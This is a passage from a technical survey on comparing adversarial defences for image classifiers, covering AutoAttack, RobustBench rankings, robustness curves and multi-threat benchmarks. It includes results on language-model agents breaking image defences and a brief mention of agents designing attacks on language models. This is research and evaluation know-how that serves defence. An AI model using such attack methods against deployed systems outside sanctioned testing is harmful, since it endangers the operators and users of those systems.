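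Running each attack until more computation stops lowering accuracy makes more sense. For ensemble diversity, that happened at about 250 steps. For asymmetrical adversarial training, 200 steps and ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This is partly why Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a much stronger attack existed. But an attack can stop improving because its loss is unsuitable, so testers should try several losses before concluding that accuracy has levelled off.

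Equal compute is a better standard for comparing attacks with each other, because such comparisons also measure efficiency. Cinà and colleagues warn that many attack evaluations use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal compute, which can bias the results.

### Attacks built by programs and language models

If a program designed the attacks, every defence could face an equally skilled attacker. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that this was impossible because each defence needs its own analysis. They noted that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defences that their own attacks broke completely.

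*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* challenged this view a year later. Its program, which assembles attacks from a fixed list of components, found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack for 10 of 24 defences. But the program can't create new components, so it could use logit matching, for example, only if its designers had already listed it.

Language-model agents can write new code, so they don't have this restriction. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they attack 75 implementations of image defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues took 24 of these from a self-study course that rewrites published defences to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 are research code from 46 papers. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images, keeping the changes within the usual limit. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy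 on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two attackers did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on tidy code was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

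An earlier version of the study shows where agents got stuck on the four successive steps of an attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, carried out FGSM on 13 and extended this to PGD on 11. Most failures therefore came before the agent had carried out even a one-step attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

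The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so 37% is not a good estimate of what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than thirty existing methods within a fixed compute budget.

Such tests are already cheap. In the earlier version of the study, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Testers could therefore run the same agent on every defence in a comparison, including the many that no outside expert has attacked. Every defence would then face an attacker with the same skill and resources, but the agent might still miss a larger share of errors in some defences than in others. If it can't run a defence's outdated code, for example, the defence's accuracy won't change, and the defence will look robust whatever its design. Testers would need to report such cases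 as failed tests and leave them out of the ranking.

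## Does one standard attack for every defence make the comparison fair?

If every defence faces the same attacks with the same settings, no defence gets an easier test because its designers lacked time or skill. This is the purpose of AutoAttack, the suite by Croce and Hein that lowered many of the scores above. Researchers still use it widely; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used it to measure robustness on 1,024 images. A fixed suite puts the same effort into testing each defence, but it may still miss more errors on one defence than on another.

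### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four of these attacks fail on it:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and looks for the nearest point on it. It uses nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
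4. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Ordinary PGD needs a step size chosen in advance, and a bad choice can make a network look robust. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16 on the 0–255 scale for a budget of 8, so that it can explore the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss so far hasn't improved since. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

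Croce and Hein used the same settings for every dataset, network and norm, so a tester only has to supply the network, the images and the budget. Fixed settings are occasionally worse than manual choices. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had defences with obfuscated gradients, for which a very large constant step worked best.

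The four attacks complement each other because they fail on different networks. These are four of Croce and Hein's results:

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
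| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

FAB caused no errors on the first network but broke the third completely. APGD with cross-entropy worked well on the second network but hardly at all on the third. The DLR version of APGD was the most dependable, always within 12 points of the best single attack. Each of the other three trailed the best attack by at least 59 points on some network.

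### What AutoAttack did to published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the designers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. Some original figures cover only part of the test set, so very small differences mean little.

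The order changed too. Twenty-five of the networks used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and these four moved a long way or ended up first:

| Network | Reported | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.5% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.9% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.5% | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 17 | 44.0% | 10 |

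None of this required studying a particular defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but they don't consider it the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks defences by running AutoAttack on all of them. Its organisers argue that adaptive evaluations are slow and "cannot be standardized by definition", because each defence faces an attack designed for it. They still invite people to submit adaptive results, which they regard as complementary.

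Each ranking uses one dataset and one fixed limit on perturbation size. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying scores from papers. According to Croce and colleagues, a new entry must come with a public paper and normally the trained weights.

The ranking has two safeguards against a misleading AutoAttack score. One is a warning that appears if the Square attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a drop that large is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of the k-winners-take-all defence, where Square lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. When they reran Square with 30 restarts, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

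The other safeguard is a column for "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. RobustBench ranks its entries by this column.

### Which defences the rules exclude

RobustBench accepts a defence only if AutoAttack can be expected to work on it, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier. The examples in the table are defences described earlier.

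| Excluded | Reason | Examples | Place of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients that are generally zero | gradient attacks fail, and BPDA has to be fitted to each defence | thermometer encoding, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression | input |
| Randomness when classifying | the label can change between runs, and standard attacks become weaker | random resizing and padding, DiffPure, stochastic activation pruning | input, hidden layers |
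| An optimisation loop when classifying | backpropagation through the loop is very difficult or expensive | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | input |

The rules exclude most input defences and any defence that adds random noise to the hidden layers or the output. They barely restrict defences in the training objective, because these change the network's weights but not how it runs. The rules also allow deterministic changes to the hidden layers or output that gradients can pass through.

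Croce and colleagues admit that excluding some defences may bias the ranking, and promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for those defences appear. They decided that accurate scores mattered more than including every method, and they knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients. But most purifiers are ineligible, so adversarial training's dominance of the ranking is not evidence that it beats purification.

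### MeanSparse: a lead that disappeared

MeanSparse is a defence in the hidden layers that the rules allow. It adds an operator to a network that has already had adversarial training. The operator removes small variations in the network's features by replacing values close to a feature's average with that average. For example, with an average of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, values of 1.8 and 2.1 both become 2.0, while 2.6 stays the same. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to clean accuracy but help an attacker.

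On CIFAR-100, the designers added the operator to the WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. In the table that RobustBench showed in early April 2026, the two networks had these scores:

| | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Difference | −0.09 | +2.11 | −0.41 |

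MeanSparse seems to add 2.11 points to the original network's score under AutoAttack, but the original network ranks first on the best known scores.

The lower score for MeanSparse comes from both versions of APGD combined with BPDA. When a feature is near its average, the operator's output is constant, so its derivative is zero and the gradient through that feature is lost. Features further from the average still carry gradients, so APGD can run without BPDA, but it is missing part of the gradient information, which BPDA restores.

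This adaptation doesn't put MeanSparse at an unfair disadvantage. The original network has no such operator, so APGD with BPDA would be the same as ordinary APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. The original network's best known score comes from another attack, MALT, which found one more error in 10,000 images. Running MALT on MeanSparse could lower its 42.25% but not raise it.

The final gap is 0.41 points, or 41 images. By the earlier formula for paired results, we could distinguish this gap from chance only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 440 images, and the ranking doesn't include the number of disagreements. We can conclude that the apparent gain of 2.11 points was mostly or entirely measurement error, but not that MeanSparse makes this network less robust.

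The CIFAR-10 ranking from the same week contains three similar cases. Two are also MeanSparse networks. The third, Stable Neural ODE, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Addition | Gain over original network, AutoAttack | Gain over original network, best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
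| Stable Neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16 | +4.70 | −2.36 |

A simple attack worked better against Stable Neural ODE. The tester ran APGD on the original network and tested the resulting adversarial images on the modified one, which lowered its accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. The last two drops in accuracy in the table are too large for the choice of test images to explain.

The MeanSparse networks don't seem to have triggered the warning flag. The flag compares the Square attack with the gradient attacks, so it can miss a case where the gradients are good enough for those attacks to outperform Square but not to find all the errors.

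### How often AutoAttack's score is too high

The CIFAR-10 ranking lists 98 defended networks. For 82 of them, the best known accuracy equals the AutoAttack accuracy. For another 12, other evaluations lowered the accuracy by less than 0.4 points. For the remaining four (the two MeanSparse networks, Stable Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all), the difference is between 2 and 11 points.

All four change the network's architecture, whereas most of the other entries are adversarially trained networks with ordinary layers. This suggests that AutoAttack ranks that large group fairly but tends to favour networks with unusual components. The evidence isn't conclusive, because equal scores can also mean that nobody has tried a better attack, and people are more likely to attack a defence that looks suspicious or is claimed to set a record.

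Two networks allow a stricter check of AutoAttack because their accuracy under attack has a proven lower bound. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a network in Croce and Hein's study kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and had a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so AutoAttack can have overestimated its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, so AutoAttack may be less accurate on other networks.

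### The same attack in different code

A standard attack also needs a standard implementation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original projects. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and recorded the smallest successful change it found. They compared this with the smallest change any of the attacks had found for the same image. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image.

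APGD's scores varied greatly with the code:

| Test | Better version | Worse version | Main difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | about 26% (ART library) | one random start or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

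Two papers that both report accuracy "under APGD" could have run attacks of very different strength. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. In one test, an attack succeeded on only 38% of images even with no limit on how much it could change them, a clear sign that it wasn't working.

A low score can result from the limit on passes rather than from bad code. ART's version used up its 2,000 passes on extra random starts before it could try smaller changes. Those extra starts might help in a test with one fixed perturbation budget and no limit on passes. But Cinà and colleagues point out in their later paper that, without a limit, attacks that restart or tune themselves internally would have an advantage.

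The results also support AutoAttack's use of targeted APGD, which had the highest score in ℓ∞ on both datasets. They support its combination of attacks too, because no single attack reached 100% in any norm, so several together should find more errors. RobustBench avoids the problem of different code by running the same program on every entry.

### Tuning a defence to the test

Designers who know the test in advance can adjust their defences to it, even without meaning to. Suppose a designer tries five versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack misses errors on 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 6% of the images, so the versions score between 51% and 56%. The designer publishes the last version because it scores highest, but its lead consists entirely of errors that AutoAttack missed.

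Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and invite adaptive attacks partly to counter it. The MeanSparse results are an example of such a mistake, but they don't show that the designers tuned MeanSparse to AutoAttack, because a component that blocks some gradients can raise the score without any tuning.

Attacks can become tuned to well-known defences in the same way. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks only on Mądry and colleagues' network and the TRADES network. On the first network, the two best attacks in the ranking differed by 0.03 points, so it is hard to tell from that network whether a new attack is better. Croce and colleagues recommend testing attacks on many networks instead.

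Changing the suite from time to time would make it harder to tune defences to it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a program that assembles suites from AutoAttack's component attacks. But a new combination of the same attacks would not have included BPDA, which was needed to test MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack clearly does better with a similar amount of computation.

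### What a common test can settle

A standard test is most useful for questions about large groups of networks, since nobody can design hundreds of adaptive attacks. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of them without any defence. They measured how much of its clean accuracy each network kept under FGSM and PGD. When they repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, almost all their conclusions about training methods and architectures stayed the same.

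The table shows four of the comparisons with ordinary supervised training. A score of 0.5 means the networks kept half of their clean accuracy on average. A1 is a recipe for training on unattacked images for 600 epochs.

| Change in training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A1 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
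| Semi-supervised training | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

Adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger suite. The two tests therefore probably used different budgets, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Adversarial training helps a great deal in both tests. A1 appears to help almost as much under FGSM and PGD, but helps only very slightly under AutoAttack. The gains from the last two methods disappear under AutoAttack.

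The order of individual networks changed much more than the conclusions about groups. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. One reason is that AutoAttack left most of the undefended networks with almost no accuracy, which makes their order less informative. Hesse and colleagues therefore preferred the weaker attacks for their study, which compared mostly undefended networks. AutoAttack's ability to break networks that only appear robust is, however, an advantage when comparing defences.

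## How can defences built for different perturbations or attackers be compared?

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, but the evaluator still has to choose the norm and maximum size of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Other designers train for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, for recoloured or distorted images, or for attackers who never see the weights. Even with perfect attacks, scores from these settings would measure different kinds of robustness.

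### Budgets in different norms

For any change δ to an image with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each permit changes that the other forbids. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation ranges from its ℓ∞ norm, when only one value changes, to √d times its ℓ∞ norm, when all d values change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the ℓ∞ budget permits an ℓ2 change of up to 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. However, the ℓ2 budget lets the attacker move a single colour value by 127 steps out of 255, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

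The inequalities allow two safe conversions. A network that resists every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 also resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.031. One that resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 also resists every ℓ∞ change up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Both converted budgets are too small to be much use, since the first is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget and the second is less than a third of the usual ℓ∞ budget.

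Linear classifiers show why no exchange rate can do better. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the distance from an image to the boundary of a linear classifier with weights w. If the correct class leads by m, the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error is m/‖w‖₂, and the smallest ℓ∞ change is m/‖w‖₁. Suppose classifier A looks at one colour value and classifier B weighs all 3,072 equally:

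| | Weights | Lead | Smallest ℓ2 change | Smallest ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one weight of 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3,072 weights of 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |

At the usual budgets, A withstands any ℓ∞ attack but not every ℓ2 attack, and B does the opposite.

For a single linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every image's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant. With a curved boundary, the factor can differ between images. In one of Göpfert and colleagues' examples, every point has an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances vary from point to point.

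### Robustness curves

Within one norm, we can avoid choosing a budget by plotting accuracy against all of them. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get image x wrong, with d(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. The robustness curve is

R(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images with d(xᵢ) > ε

The curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget starts at the clean accuracy and cannot rise as the budget grows. Like a single measured score, a measured curve can overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it.

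Two classifiers' accuracy curves can cross, so which one ranks higher can depend on the perturbation budget. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 2/255 for half of classifier A's images and 20/255 for the other half, while for B it is at 6/255 for every image. At a budget of 4/255, B has 100% accuracy and A has 50%. At 8/255, A still has 50% and B has 0%. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has higher accuracy at every budget on the first list and the other has higher accuracy at every budget on the second.

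They also found crossings in practice. These are the accuracies of four small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD, each trained with a different method:

| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

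Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three are within the range that researchers use for CIFAR-10. Yet Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at only one budget.

Curves can also show whether a defence has adapted to its training budget. On MNIST, one network's curve became steeper at about the budget used in training. This could mean that training had pushed the class boundaries only just beyond that distance, in which case the network would score well at that budget but worse at slightly larger ones.

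Dong and colleagues presented the main results of their 2020 benchmark as two kinds of curve. The benchmark covered 15 attacks and 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The first kind of curve shows accuracy against the budget, with the number of attack steps or queries fixed. For attacks such as FGSM that need a budget in advance, they used binary search to find the smallest budget that works on each image. The second kind shows accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries, with the budget fixed.

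On the first kind of curve, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. These budgets are about 13 and 38 steps on the 0–255 scale, so the change in ranking matters only to users who worry about perturbations well above the usual budget of 8 steps.

On a curve of accuracy against attack steps, a defence that falls to 0% after 100 steps looks better than one that falls to 0% after 10, although neither is robust. The curve does show whether accuracy has levelled off by the last step.

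### Attack ensembles and the attack frontier

Drawing a curve with AutoAttack requires running it again at every budget. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which give a distance for each image, and therefore a whole curve, in a single run. Their pool contains seven such attacks, including a version of APGD that they adapted, and covers ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass. The pool also includes runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes.

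For each image, they keep the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. The resulting curve is the network's attack frontier, the lowest curve the pool can produce. Running the whole pool on every new defence would take too long, so they build smaller ensembles that come close to the frontier:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, calculate how much closer to the frontier the ensemble would get if that attack had more queries, averaged over 17 networks.
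3. Make the change with the largest gain per added query.
4. Repeat until the ensemble has used its allowance of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

They then tested the ensembles on 13 other networks. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. These comparisons are slightly rough because AutoAttack produces no curve, so the researchers joined its results at ten budgets with straight lines.

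At the usual budgets alone, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack in ℓ2, but 0.2 points higher in ℓ∞. AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for testing at the standard ℓ∞ budget.

The smaller ensembles can save work when a new defence is weak. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, because more queries can only lower the new curve and the new defence will be worse under the 12,000-query ensemble.

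### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

A ranking needs a single number per curve. Scionis and colleagues first take, for each image, the largest distance that any defence in the comparison achieved. These distances describe an imaginary defence that is as robust on every image as the best real one. Its curve, R*, is the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a defence f divides the area under its curve by the area under the frontier:

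DOI(f) = ∫ R_f(ε) dε / ∫ R*(ε) dε

Both integrals run from 0 to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A DOI of 1, or 100%, means that no other defence in the pool did better on any image.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, because each image adds 1/N to the curve's height until the budget reaches its distance. We can therefore calculate the DOI from a list of distances. Here is an invented example with three images and distances in units of 1/255:

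| | A | B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| DOI | 86% | 71% | 100% |

A has the higher DOI, but B classifies all three images correctly at a budget of 4/255, while A classifies only two correctly. The DOI removes the need to pick a budget by weighting all budgets equally, but someone who cares mainly about small changes may prefer B. The integral may also include budgets so large that people could no longer recognise the image.

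Which of two CIFAR-10 networks is more accurate under attack can depend on the ℓ2 budget. One network was trained against ℓ∞ changes, and the other against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first had 70.3% accuracy and the second 58.9%, but their curves cross at a larger budget. Their DOIs in ℓ2 are 59.5% and 60.4%, respectively.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets to see how far rankings depend on the budget. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Each test used 1,000 images, so chance may explain some of the swaps between defences with similar scores.

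Changing the norm had an even larger effect. The table gives the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The network that ranks first in ℓ∞ ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. Training another network against three norms helped with sparse changes but left it 15th in ℓ∞. But three ImageNet networks from one project, all trained only against ℓ∞ changes, ranked in the top four in every norm, so a defence that is strong in one norm doesn't have to be weak in the others.

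DOI values depend on which defences are in the pool. Adding a better defence raises the frontier and lowers the other defences' scores, but their order doesn't change because all scores in a norm share the same denominator. A DOI of 80% in ℓ2 does not represent the same robustness as 80% in ℓ∞, since each norm has its own frontier.

A more serious limit is that the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this pool can't fairly test defences that obfuscate gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. Such a defence could get a high DOI because the attacks failed, which would also raise the frontier for the other defences.

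### Recoloured and distorted images

Some attacks have no natural budget in any of these norms. An attacker can shift an image's colours or bend it slightly, which changes many pixel values a lot without making the picture hard to recognise. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on the way JPEG stores images, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity.

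They avoid converting budgets by comparing each defence with a specialist. For every attack and strength, they train a small network, a ResNet-18, against exactly that attack. The competitiveness ratio of a defence is

CR = 100 × (accuracy of the defence under the attack) / (accuracy of the specialist under the attack)

If a defence keeps 45% accuracy under a colour attack and the specialist keeps 60%, the ratio is 75%. If the defence keeps 3% under a distortion and the specialist also keeps 60%, the ratio is 5%. The ratio depends on the specialist's accuracy, so a defence with a larger network than the specialist's could score above 100%.

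Dai and colleagues publish one ranking by the average ratio and another by the lowest. The leaders are different:

| | Highest average ratio | Highest worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.76 | 3.30 |
| Trained against | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | LPIPS changes |
| Clean accuracy | 88.9% | 72.5% |

A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Spatial distortions were generally the hardest attacks to defend against. Even the best defence against elastic distortion, one kind of spatial distortion, had an average ratio of only 38.

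The worst case often did not improve when the average did. In separate experiments with networks trained against LPIPS changes, using a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but hardly changed the lowest. Longer training raised the average but reduced the lowest ratio, and the reduction was due to elastic distortions.

The benchmark also measures how suddenly a defence fails outside its training conditions. It takes pairs of attacks of similar difficulty, at least one of them used in training, and divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The largest result is the stability constant, and lower is better. The defence with the best average ratio has a constant of 1,901, and the second-best has 458. These numbers are hard to interpret because the divisor is almost zero when two attacks are almost equally difficult.

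MultiRobustBench has the same exclusion rules as RobustBench, so it can't tell us how most purifiers cope with colour shifts or distortions.

### Mean, worst case or separate scores

Each way of summarising results over several threat models assumes something about the attacker:

| What the report gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | the attacker chooses types of change in fixed proportions, whatever the defence |
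| Lowest accuracy for any type | the attacker knows the defence's weakest point and uses that type on every image |
| Per-image worst case | the attacker can try every type on every image |
| A separate score for each type | nothing about the attacker's choice |

Like DeepSec's averages, Dai and colleagues' average doesn't reflect how often attacks occur in practice. It weights every attack type and strength equally, so it describes a defence's general breadth rather than its likely performance against a particular attacker.

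For security, the per-image worst case is the most cautious choice, but it depends heavily on which threat models are included. A single attack strong enough to break every defence brings all their scores close to zero and hides the differences between them. The worst-case ranking in *MultiRobustBench* nearly shows this effect, as its top three defences score only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47.

Reporting a separate score for each type of perturbation keeps the most information. Users can then set a minimum score for each type that matters to them and ignore the rest. For example, someone protecting a traffic-sign classifier against stickers might require high accuracy under patch attacks and care little about faint changes to every pixel. If one of two defences scores higher on every relevant type, the user can rank them without deciding how much weight to give each type. Otherwise, the choice depends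 on which attacks the user expects.

### Attackers who know less

Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. Dong and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 networks against several kinds of attacker at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, BIM is the iterated form of FGSM, and NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks that use up to 20,000 queries. Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions.

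| Network | BIM, white-box | BIM, transferred | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

Random self-ensemble leads under NES, probably because its random outputs disrupt the attacker's gradient estimates. It falls behind TRADES under NATTACK, which also uses only the model's output scores, so its lead depended on the particular attack and not just on the attacker's limited access. Under the transfer attack, an undefended network and Mądry and colleagues' network have similar accuracy, partly because the undefended one has higher clean accuracy.

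*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether white-box rankings still hold under black-box attacks. It ran 14 black-box attacks on nine ImageNet networks from RobustBench, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks that did better under AutoAttack generally did better under the black-box attacks too, but the differences among the strongest networks almost disappeared. For example, the Square attack had a success rate of 20.6% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and between 8.6% and 8.9% against each of four much stronger networks.

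One exception was a network that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It came second under AutoAttack, with 58.5% accuracy, but did worse against seven of the black-box attacks than networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half causes this, because attackers often build their examples on ordinary networks. The high AutoAttack score can still be right, since it reflects how many images have adversarial examples, not how easily a black-box attacker can find them.

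The attacker's choice of substitute model had a large effect in general. The table shows success rates for GHOST, a transfer attack, and BASES, which combines several substitutes and uses the target's answers to adjust their weights:

| Attack | Substitutes | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | ordinary | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| GHOST | robust | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| BASES | ordinary | 81.1% | 1.3% |
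| BASES | robust included | 17.9% | 12.6% |

A tester who used only ordinary substitutes would greatly overestimate how well the robust network resists transfer attacks, and one who used only robust substitutes would overestimate how well the ordinary network resists them.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examines how attacks transfer between defences of the same kind. The attacker uses one substitute and never queries the target, and every system classifies all the test images correctly without an attack. At 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, while examples from a robust Swin-B, which has a very different architecture, fooled it 7.0% of the time. The substitute's robustness therefore mattered more for transfer to a robust network than having the same architecture.

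The four robust networks in this study ranked in nearly the same order under white-box PGD as they did on average under transfer attacks. ConvNeXt-B was the hardest to fool and ViT-B the easiest in both cases. The middle two swapped places, but the white-box attack's success rates against them had differed by only 0.2 points.

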